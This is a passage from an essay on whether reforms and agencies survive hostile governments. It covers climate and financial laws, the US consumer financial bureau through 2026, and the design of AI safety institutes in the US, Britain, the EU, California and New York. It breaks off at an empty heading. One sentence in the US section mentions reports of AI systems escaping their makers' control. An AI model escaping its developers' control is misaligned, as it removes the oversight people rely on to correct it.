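Airline deregulation matched that description in 1978, and it lasted. The warning sign describes nearly every general-interest reform, so it can't distinguish the reforms that last from those that fail. It might be more useful to ask whether a law forces the affected groups to adapt at once or lets them wait. Airlines had to find new routes and fares or go out of business, while farmers received fixed payments whatever they did. An analyst could have seen that difference before either law took effect, but two cases are too few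 to show that it determines whether a reform lasts.

Lockwood has come closest to a real test of Patashnik's framework, because he applied it to Britain's Climate Change Act only five years after the Act passed. His article *The political sustainability of climate policy* (2013) concluded that the Act remained at risk. It had created new institutions, but they had taken little power from the old ones. The Chicago Policy Review's summary of the article, *The UK Climate Change Act is a Story of Political, Not Environmental*, reports that the six largest energy companies had invested more than £6.5 billion in renewable energy. But they still owned many polluting power stations and did not join the campaign for a stricter electricity target.

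For a decade the forecast looked too pessimistic. The main parties supported the Act, and other countries copied it. But in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. Reform UK, a party further to the right, had already said it would scrap the Act's target of net zero emissions. Lockwood returned to his argument in *The political sustainability of climate policy revisited* (University of Sussex, 2025) and noted that the two parties together had 48 per cent support in the polls.

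He thinks the parties' agreement on climate policy had protected the Act, while observers had assumed that the Act kept the parties in agreement. Jobs in green industries were visible in only a few places, trade unions were ambivalent about them, and households were still paying for old subsidies through their electricity bills. He quotes the economist Adam Posen, who similarly argues that central banks are protected by their supporters in society and that a statute alone cannot protect them.

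This is reasonably good evidence for the framework, because Lockwood identified the missing supporters long before any large party threatened repeal. It is weaker as a prediction, because in 2013 he also thought repeal very unlikely and accepted that the Act might fail even without repeal, so few outcomes would have proved him wrong. His later explanation relies heavily on the rise of Reform UK, which did not exist when he made the forecast. A stricter test would be to state, before the next British election, which companies, unions and voters should be able to save the Act if its opponents win.

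## What happens to an agency built in a crisis once its opponents govern?

Airlines and power companies began to defend reform only after they had spent years investing in hubs and pollution controls. A law passed in a crisis may not have that much time, because public attention fades quickly while the industry it regulates stays organised.

### The attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. At first, a problem worries only experts and a few interest groups. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which becomes confident that the government can solve the problem quickly. People next learn how expensive a solution would be, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest declines as they become discouraged or bored and another issue catches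 their attention. Finally, the public neglects the problem for a long period, though interest occasionally revives.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to follow this course if it hurt only a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited many people or a powerful few, and was no longer exciting. Abusive lending fits well because most borrowers never lose a home, some lenders profit from bad loans, and loan terms make dull news once the foreclosures stop.

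He nevertheless expected agencies created at the peak to outlast it. He wrote that new institutions and programmes "almost always persist", and gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran President Johnson's campaign against poverty. Yet in 1973 President Nixon installed an acting director to dismantle the office. A court stopped the dismantling, but Congress replaced the office two years later and abolished its successor in 1981.

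*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea on 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. In almost every policy area, these organisational changes had a clear peak decade. Of the twelve areas that could be compared with opinion polls, seven peaked in the same decade as public concern and four peaked a decade later.

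After the peak, governments mostly reworked what they had already built. In commerce, replacements rose from 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s. Activity stayed well above its earlier level, which supports Downs's view that governments seldom return to ignoring a problem. But these data cover only changes, so they do not measure what share of new agencies survived unchanged.

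### How financial reforms wear down after a crash

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, applies a similar argument to finance. Investors are numerous but scattered, so they usually lose political contests to banks, which are few, rich and well organised. A crash changes this for a while because it encourages ambitious politicians to organise the public behind a new law. Once the crisis passes, the banks regain their advantage. Officials then carry out the new law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and legislators eventually cut it back, a pattern Coffee calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

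Some invented numbers show why the damage tends to come in that order. Suppose the reformers' normal political strength is 30 and a crash adds 90, while the industry's strength is always 80. Either side needs a lead of 30 to pass a law, but only 5 to influence how officials carry it out. In the crisis the reformers lead by 40 and pass their law. If their extra strength halves every year, the industry leads by 5 after one year, 27.5 after two and almost 39 after three. It can start to weaken the rules after one year, but it cannot change the statute until after the second. Veto points raise only the lead needed to pass a new law, so they don't protect the rules in the meantime.

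Coffee's best example in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018) is bankers' bonuses. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the 2008 financial crisis, required regulators to curb bonuses that encouraged excessive risks. Coffee reports that they proposed rules in 2011, circulated a new version in 2016 and adopted neither. President Obama, who had signed the law, was in office throughout those years, so a hostile successor cannot explain the failure. A coalition that prepares only for the next election may lose much of its policy to lobbyists before then.

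Congress could have reduced this danger by writing the limits on bonuses into the statute. In *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, Lavertu (2013) studied significant American laws from 1947 to 1992 and found that Congress delegated less authority on the kinds of issues that attract more public attention. Dodd-Frank does not fit that pattern well because it left agencies to write hundreds of rules. Finance was probably too complicated for Congress to settle the details while the public was still paying attention.

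In 2018 Congress amended the statute, raising the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Coffee thought the old threshold was probably too low, but he warned that Countrywide, the largest lender of risky mortgages before the crisis, had held assets between the two figures. Silicon Valley Bank, also in that range with about $209 billion, collapsed in 2023. It had managed its risks badly, so the change in the law was at most one cause.

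Coffee's sine curve is hard to refute because he gives it no timetable. By his own account, the financial laws of the 1930s stayed largely intact for about fifty years, while Dodd-Frank did so for a few years at most. Coffee also accepts that some retreat may correct mistakes legislators made in a hurry. He finds no similar retreat in Europe, where no single party can take over the European Union's institutions in one election. That fits the theory of veto points, although he allows that Europe might be at an earlier point on the curve.

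### How Congress protected the consumer bureau

Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is probably the best recent test of political insurance. Its creators gave it unusually strong protection but lost the House within months, and their opponents have since run the bureau twice.

Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed such an agency in 2007. Several regulators shared responsibility for consumer loans, and Coffee notes that the Federal Reserve in particular had a reputation for neglecting it. Warren modelled her proposal on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of the three agencies whose awkward design Moe had analysed. She argued that the government kept dangerous toasters off the market and should do the same for dangerous mortgages.

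The bureau's creators expected banks to attack it through its budget. The Senate committee behind the bill noted that the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, had faced repeated pressure because it relied on annual appropriations. Congress therefore let the new bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve. Each year the director could request whatever the bureau reasonably needed, up to 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses in 2009, adjusted for inflation.

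The director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had a five-year term, and the president could dismiss him only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The bureau belonged to the Federal Reserve System, but the central bank could not direct its work. The bureau did not have to send its rules to the White House for review. Congress gave it power over "unfair, deceptive, or abusive" practices and let state attorneys general enforce the ban on them too, so a hostile director could not stop all enforcement.

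Warren and the Obama administration had both proposed a commission, but Congress chose a single director. One person can act faster than a commission and cannot be deadlocked by colleagues from the other party, but a president can take control by replacing just that person.

Opponents also shaped the design, as Moe would expect. The bill passed the Senate with 60 votes, exactly the number it had needed to overcome a filibuster, and three of them came from Republicans. The final law exempted most car dealers and left the routine examination of smaller banks to their existing regulators. It also let a council of other financial regulators overturn the bureau's rules by a two-thirds vote.

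### What happened to each protection

The bureau needed a director to use some of its new powers over lenders that were not banks, and Republicans took advantage of this before it opened. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators, a minority but enough to filibuster, promised to block any nominee until Congress replaced the post with a board and took control of the bureau's budget. Obama appointed Richard Cordray without the Senate's consent in January 2012, and the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013.

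Removal protection then kept Cordray, a Democrat, in office for ten months after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In that time he finished two large rules. One stopped financial companies from using contracts to block group lawsuits, and the other restricted payday loans. Congress repealed the lawsuit rule within four months, using a special procedure that prevents a filibuster. A later Trump appointee withdrew the core of the payday rule in 2020.

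Cordray resigned in November 2017, and Trump named his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, as acting head. Mulvaney had once called the bureau a "sick, sad joke". For one quarter he asked the Federal Reserve for no money and ran the bureau on its reserves. He could do this because Congress had put the director in charge of the budget to protect it from hostile legislators. Mulvaney also dismissed an advisory committee whose members had criticised him for refusing to meet them. By late 2018, Coffee thought the bureau was inactive.

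In June 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove a single director with so much authority, but it left the rest of the bureau intact. The ruling helped Democrats first. Trump's confirmed director, Kathy Kraninger, had begun a five-year term in December 2018, but President Biden obtained her resignation on his first day in office in January 2021. Trump used the same power to remove Biden's director, Rohit Chopra, in February 2025.

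If the protection had survived, it might have worked as insurance for the Democrats by preserving their control of the bureau after they lost the presidency. If Kraninger had served her full term, they would have lacked that control for almost three of Biden's four years. But a successor whom the Senate confirmed in early 2024 could have stayed until early 2029, throughout Trump's second term.

The funding arrangement fared better in court. Payday lenders argued that the Constitution required Congress to set the bureau's budget more directly, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two in 2024. In July 2025 Republicans in Congress lowered the cap from 12 per cent to 6.5 per cent as part of a large tax and spending law, using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. An earlier version would have cut the cap to zero, but the Senate's adviser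 on procedure ruled that this broke the rules for such bills.

Russell Vought, Trump's budget director and the bureau's acting head from February 2025, tried to go further without a new law. He ordered staff to stop most work and declined the next payment from the Federal Reserve. That November, the Justice Department argued that the bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits, and that the Federal Reserve had none because it was losing money. A federal judge rejected this argument in December, and Vought requested more money in January 2026.

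### The bureau in late 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, describes an agency that still exists but does much less. After announcing new priorities, the bureau's leaders closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations of financial companies and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. They have since begun one new case, compared with between 8 and 56 a year in earlier years.

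The bureau lost 679 employees, almost 40 per cent of its staff, through retirements and voluntary departures between January 2025 and July 2026. Its leaders also want to cut the workforce by 67 per cent, to roughly 570 positions, and litigation over that plan continues. In 2025 a court had already blocked mass dismissals after the employees' union argued that the bureau would be unable to perform the duties its statute required. The statute's list of duties has therefore protected the bureau at least as well as its director's job security did.

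Other changes make the bureau's past work harder to use. The bureau has removed more than a decade of consumer guidance and public records from its website, according to *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* (Berry, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the bureau will also stop publishing customers' own accounts of their complaints. A later director could restore the documents, but consumer advocates have meanwhile lost evidence that might have helped them revive public interest.

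Vought's time as acting director ended on 1 August 2026, and Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, replaced him (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). Trump's nominee for permanent director is Brian Johnson, a former executive at the bank Capital One who was the bureau's deputy director during Trump's first term. A Senate committee approved him on a party-line vote on 17 September (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*).

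State enforcement has been harder to stop. Wolak (2026), in *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure*, reports that states were expanding their enforcement in July while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. The bureau has withdrawn from joint enforcement with states, and GAO notes that the quality of supervision varies from state to state. Customers therefore have much less protection in some states than in others.

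Even hostile leaders have not abandoned every popular cause. Law360's *CFPB Eyes Credit-Card Late Fees For Possible Rulemaking* reports that the bureau was preparing to request information about credit-card late fees. Under Biden it had capped most of them at $8, but banks helped defeat the cap in court. A request for information falls far short of a new cap, but high prices had kept attention on the issue, so this may be one of the revivals that Downs described.

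### What the Supreme Court decided in *Slaughter*

The 2020 ruling did not apply to commissions with several members. On 29 June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three, allowing the president to also dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. NPR notes that Congress had created many agencies since 1935 assuming they would have some independence from the White House.

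Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority's decision on the Constitution's statement that "the executive power" belongs to a president. According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority reasoned that all power in the executive branch is therefore the president's, and that he must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. The majority also argued that the First Congress accepted this view when it created the first departments in 1789. It concluded that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies on the government's behalf.

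Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that its framers did not debate it at their convention. She argued that early politicians and judges had disagreed about it far more than the majority admitted. The ruling upset a practice that went back to the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887. The majority had exempted the Federal Reserve, and she asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule.

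In this ruling, the Court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers whom an agency's head has appointed, or whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court. The Congressional Research Service says the decision might also affect the job protection of ordinary civil servants. That would matter for Horn's view that a permanent civil service is a way to make policies last.

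### Protection that opponents can remove without a new law

Moe and Caldwell thought American laws were secure against reversal because opponents had to win at so many veto points. The bureau's opponents passed some laws, but they made their largest gains without legislation. Trump twice put the bureau under people who did not want it to do much, first in 2017, when Cordray resigned, and again in 2025, when the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling let him dismiss Chopra. Moe had foreseen that presidents would use appointments this way. He gave less thought to the threat from courts, and expected an agency's supporters to seek court-like procedures to shelter it from politics.

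Insulation is worth less when it might fail. In the earlier insurance example, a coalition with an even chance of losing power would give up 20 per cent of its policy's value to raise the chance of survival from 30 to 70 per cent. If a court or a hostile appointee has a 50 per cent chance of making the protection useless, the average chance of survival rises only to 50 per cent, so the coalition should give up no more than 10 per cent.

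Veto points can also protect the opponents' gains. Congress gave commissions such as the FTC broad powers partly because presidents could not fully control them. The Court removed that limit on presidential control but left the powers in place. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that a president would probably veto any attempt to take the powers back, so Congress might need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto.

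At a House hearing in July 2026, Republicans asked Vought how to write legislation that would permanently reduce the bureau's authority. Berry (2026), in *Republicans ask CFPB's Vought how to curb agency's power*, reports a consensus among them that administrative changes were not enough. A future director could resume enforcement as easily as Vought had stopped it. The Republicans now wanted the same kind of protection from their successors that Democrats had sought in 2010.

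Most of the devices in the table of insulating features near the beginning still exist in American law, but they protect less than they used to:

| Device | Position in late 2026 | What a hostile government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Removal protection | Gone for the FTC and doubtful for most other boards that regulate private parties | Dismiss members over policy |
| Fixed terms | Still in statutes | End a term early wherever removal protection has gone |
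| Party-balanced board | Still in statutes | Dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty |
| Detailed statute | In force | Do the minimum that the text requires |
| Required procedures | In force | Leave rules in place but stop enforcing them |
| Funding outside the annual budget | Lawful, as the 2024 ruling confirmed | Lower the cap by law, or appoint a head who asks for less |
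| Exemption from budget review | Congress can still grant it | Dismiss a head who submits an unwelcome budget |
| Court review | In force | Drop cases, since courts rarely order an agency to prosecute |

The surviving devices are better at stopping an agency from doing something new than at making it continue its work. They therefore help a coalition that mainly wants to keep a rule on the books more than one that needs inspectors to visit banks every year.

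Coffee proposed a permanent watchdog to defend a financial reform after public interest faded. The president would appoint the first members, who would then choose their successors. Industry fees would fund it. Its main power would be to criticise weak rules in public, though it might also be able to delay them for up to a year. After *Slaughter*, a body that only gives its opinion is probably safer than one that can delay rules, because the Court defined executive power partly as carrying out a law against private parties. But a watchdog without formal powers depends on people listening to it, and Coffee wondered how much prestige still counts in politics.

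### Was formal independence ever worth much?

If independent agencies were never very independent, *Slaughter* changed less than it seems. Neal Devins, a law professor, and David Lewis, the political scientist who studied agencies' design and survival, argued in *The Independent Agency Myth* (2023) that both parties had exaggerated the difference between independent agencies and ordinary ones. Gorsuch made a similar point in his concurring opinion, writing that the term "independent" was "always a bit of a misnomer" (quoted in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, by Pacific Legal Foundation, a legal group that favours limited government).

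Presidents had other ways to influence commissions. They usually chose the chair, who ran the staff and set the agenda. They could fill vacant seats with loyal members of their own party or leave them empty. Mulvaney needed no court ruling to reduce the consumer bureau's activity in 2017, because Cordray had resigned. This argument also fits Lewis's earlier finding that fixed terms were only weakly linked to an agency's survival.

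But a delay in losing control can still be valuable. Snyder and Weingast estimate that presidents took about two years, or half a term, to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board. A president who can dismiss members at will does not have to wait. The Trump administration also fought in the Supreme Court for the power to remove commissioners, which suggests that the old limits made a difference.

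The bureau's history supports a middle position. Removal protection helped the bureau's creators for ten months of Trump's first term and not at all in his second. Cordray used those months well, but his two main rules did not last because the Democrats no longer controlled Congress or the choice of the next director.

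## How were government AI safety bodies built, and what has happened to them?

In 2025 a court could stop the consumer bureau's leaders from dismissing most of its staff because Congress had listed the bureau's duties in a statute. The American and British bodies that test advanced AI began without such a statute. Both governments announced them in early November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. A department can open an office in weeks, while a law may take years, so creating the bodies without legislation let both governments act while the subject had the public's attention. The European Union and two American states put their arrangements into law.

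All these arrangements concern frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Some of the bodies have changed their names, but a government can rename an office without changing its staff, or stop it from publishing without renaming it. Changes of name, mission, staff and output therefore need separate attention.

### An office inside the Commerce Department

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, which it placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Congress passed no law to create the institute. The institute could ask companies for access to their models but could not demand it. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), leading companies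 voluntarily agreed to share details of their models and follow the government's testing guidelines.

The body had almost none of the features that usually insulate an agency, although ABC News calls it an "independent division" of the department. Its director had no fixed term and no protection from removal. Its money came from annual appropriations, and no statute set out its duties.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes the change as substantive because it shifted the emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also gave the centre the new task of studying whether Chinese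 models repeated Communist Party talking points and publishing the results "as appropriate".

The 2025 reorganisation changed the centre's name and part of its stated mission but left much of its technical work in place. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the centre, then called CAISI, who said in mid-2026 that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since the Biden years. Its head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, who had earlier led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

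### Three heads in four months

The larger disruption came in 2026, under the same president and commerce secretary. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, to run the centre, but he lasted only four days. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In the department's milder account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked someone else, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

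The two accounts differ on why Burns left and whether he had really started. Either way, the government could replace him without giving a legal cause or asking the Senate.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that the White House had forced out both men. Khanna offered no further evidence about Fall, so the evidence of a forced exit is much stronger for Burns.

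Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks before Fall resigned, took over as acting head while keeping that job. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November.

### Fewer reports and less influence

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave part of the government's testing to other agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) opens by crediting his administration with removing constraints that Biden placed on AI developers. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, summarised the order's main provisions in a letter to two White House officials. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop secret tests of what advanced models can do in cyberattacks, and to decide which models were capable enough to count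 as "covered frontier models". The head of the NSA would decide when to share the results with companies and researchers.

A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews. The newspaper described the halt as a pause while the government carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

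There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model helps attackers may also help attackers. Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential. But he asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible, because outside researchers build on its findings and businesses need warnings about unsafe Chinese models. The centre had published an evaluation of one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, weeks before the halt.

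The centre still published some work after the halt. In July it and its British counterpart released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna complained partly about a narrower gap, citing reports that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the administration had told it to study a year earlier. In November, ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

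Reports had also been one of the centre's few ways to influence anyone, because no company or federal agency has to follow its advice. The centre's private advice could count for little, as Transformer's account of a 2026 decision shows. The Commerce Department used export controls that year to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre had apparently tested the technology only days earlier, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But the decision came out of a contest between people close to the president, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, and the centre's evaluations seem to have had little effect on it.

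Some of this weakness dates from the institute's founding, since nobody had to obey it under Biden either. The Trump administration therefore did not take away a legal power, but it did remove some of the publicity that can partly make up for the lack of one. In May the department also deleted, without explanation, a part of its website describing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The deletion does not cancel the agreements, but outsiders can no longer easily see what the companies have promised.

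### A new name and a new line of command

An executive order dated 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers official letters, websites and reports across the executive branch (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). It defines the new term using the existing legal definition of AI, so the technology it covers has not changed. By 12 October, news reports were calling the centre by a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

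This is the clearest case in which only the name changed. The new title keeps both "standards" and "innovation" from the old one, and the order applied to every department. Counting each renaming as the end of an agency would give two closures between 2023 and 2026, although the same office continued throughout.

A less noticed change may matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. Budd's June letter fits that account, because he addressed it to Kratsios and Cairncross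 and only copied Lutnick.

In November, ABC News reported that the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its own offices. The report relied on two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The change in who directs the staff is therefore better documented than any formal transfer of their jobs.

Critics of the arrangement fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Its defenders argue that working near the president could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made, because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor.

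The Mythos episode makes the point about prominence plausible. The centre had the test results, but other people with access to the president made the decision. If the centre's senior staff had worked near the president, they might at least have been present. The move seems less likely to bring money, because Congress sets the centre's appropriation, which was still $10 million a year in November. The defenders also leave out the risk that staff who answer directly to one president's advisers are easy for the next president to replace.

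The centre's resources are small. Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which is a poor substitute for a regular budget. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The American changes have partly undone the centre. Renaming it mattered least. Its official mission moved away from safety in 2025, but its testing continued. Losing two directors and halting most publications did more damage, because the centre was left with less authority within the government and a smaller outside audience. Meanwhile, the need for an official tester grew. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not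 explained how it will check whether they comply.

### A British institute that changed governments

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in time for the Bletchley summit. It is part of the government's technology department. At the start, its legal position was about as weak as its American counterpart's, because ministers had created it by their own decision and could have closed it the same way.

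Labour won power in July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and changed its mission. It would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and serious crime, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. This was a loss for people who had wanted a government body to study unfair algorithms, but those who mainly feared catastrophic misuse lost very little and gained a new team on criminal uses of AI.

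Staff and funding have held up much better in Britain than in Washington. ABC News reports that the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Transformer puts the institute's funding at almost six times the centre's, but it uses a larger total for the centre, $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. The institute also has more than three times the centre's staff.

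When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, each company published a technical account of its models' risks. Transformer found that these accounts credited the British institute, which is testing the American models from abroad, with discovering several vulnerabilities, and the American centre with none. This is a rough measure, since the centre may have passed on findings privately.

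The institute has done this without any power to regulate. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it works by informing other parts of government, such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2025 a former AI chief at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. These ties lend some support to the Americans who want their own centre closer to the president. But the institute has kept its own budget, laboratory and publications while Leung has advised the prime minister. That is different from moving the leaders of a small office out of it.

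Labour's 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In November of that year, Kyle said legislation would make the institute a body at arm's length from ministers. No such law appears to have followed. The institute's main formal protection is probably that its staff are civil servants, whom an incoming minister cannot simply replace with political allies. This does not stop a minister from closing the institute and moving its staff to other work.

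### A European office with a law behind it

The European AI Office is also part of a larger executive body, the European Commission, which proposes and enforces European Union law. The Commission created the office by an internal decision in January 2024 and placed it in the department for digital policy. The AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments passed a few months later, sets the office apart.

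Under the Act's definitions, any reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission, so the powers belong to the Commission, which must entrust the work to the office. A future Commission could reorganise the office, but it would still have a legal duty to supervise the companies until Parliament and the member governments changed the Act. If an American commerce secretary closed the centre at NIST, no such duty would remain.

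The relevant part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

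Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, lower or raise it. This gives the office's decisions legal weight that British and American test reports lack.

The EU's AI Office lacks the independence the Federal Trade Commission once had. Its director is a European Commission official without a protected term, and the commissioners who decide whether to punish a company also want Europe's technology industry to grow and must consider trade relations with Washington. The AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the office to a dangerous model but cannot force the office to act. A cautious Commission could leave its powers largely unused without amending the Act.

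Changing the law itself takes more agreement, because the Commission has to propose the change and both Parliament and the member governments have to accept it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package that would postpone the Act's rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and give the AI Office more systems to supervise.

### What California and New York set up

California's frontier AI law relies on existing state offices and did not create an AI agency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 that would have established a Board of Frontier Models. Under the law he signed in September 2025, large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with fires and earthquakes. The state's attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1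 million per violation. The law also set up a group, with no supervisory role, to plan a public computing facility.

Using existing offices leaves opponents no new agency to abolish. It also divides control, because the governor appoints the head of emergency services but voters elect the attorney general separately. A hostile governor would therefore not automatically control enforcement. But neither office exists mainly to deal with AI, and either could neglect it when busy with other emergencies or lawsuits.

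New York did create an office. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, didn't include one, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and added an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. It is hard to say whether the deal made the law stronger or weaker overall, because it greatly reduced the fines but gave the state staff whose regular job is to watch the companies.

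The New York office will receive safety information and incident reports, make rules and publish an annual report, while the attorney general will bring the lawsuits. The amended law provides for charges on large developers to cover the office's costs, which would make it less dependent on yearly government budgets than any of the other bodies. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has no track record yet.

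### The bodies compared

The table below shows the position in early December 2026. It leaves out bills that would give the American centre its own statute, because they are still proposals.

| Body | Legal basis | Who chooses and removes its head | Money | Powers | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US centre**, in NIST | Executive decision, 2023 | The administration, at will | $10 million a year from Congress, plus a temporary loan | Tests models by agreement and gives advice | Renamed in 2025 and 2026; lost two heads; mostly stopped publishing; staff asked to report to the White House |
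| **UK AI Security Institute**, in the technology department | Ministerial decision, 2023; apparently still no statute | The government, under civil service rules | Roughly $80–90 million a year from the department's budget | Tests models by agreement and advises other agencies | Survived a change of government; renamed and refocused on security in 2025 |
| **EU AI Office**, in the European Commission | Commission decision and the AI Act, 2024 | The Commission | EU budget | Can demand information, test models and restrict them; the Commission can fine companies | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026 |
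| **California's existing offices** | State law, 2025 | Governor appoints the emergency services head; voters elect the attorney general | State budget | Receive incident reports; can seek penalties in court | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York office**, in the Department of Financial Services | State law, signed in 2025 and then amended | The department, whose own head the governor nominates and the state Senate confirms | Charges on large developers | Can make rules and collect reports; the attorney general can seek penalties | Law due to take effect in January 2027 |

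## What do the theories predict for AI safety bodies?

Moe, Horn, de Figueiredo and Patashnik developed their theories from cases such as factory inspection, tariffs and airlines. The predictions about AI safety bodies in this table are inferences from those theories, not forecasts the scholars made.

| Theory | Prediction for AI safety bodies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Moe | A government can redirect a body that has no statute at once | A hostile government tries to redirect such a body and fails |
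| Horn | Supporters invest little in a body they expect the next government to reverse | Supporters invest heavily in a body they expect to be short-lived |
| De Figueiredo | The side that rarely governs accepts the most rigid design | Usual losers ask for a flexible body, or usual winners for a rigid one |
| Patashnik | A body lasts if firms, evaluators or other agencies come to depend on it | A government easily closes a body that many depend on |

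Anyone who lists the theories' predictions in late 2026 already knows what happened to the American and British institutes, so a match with that history is weak support for the theories. Bills that Congress has not yet passed will provide better tests.

### Checking the predictions

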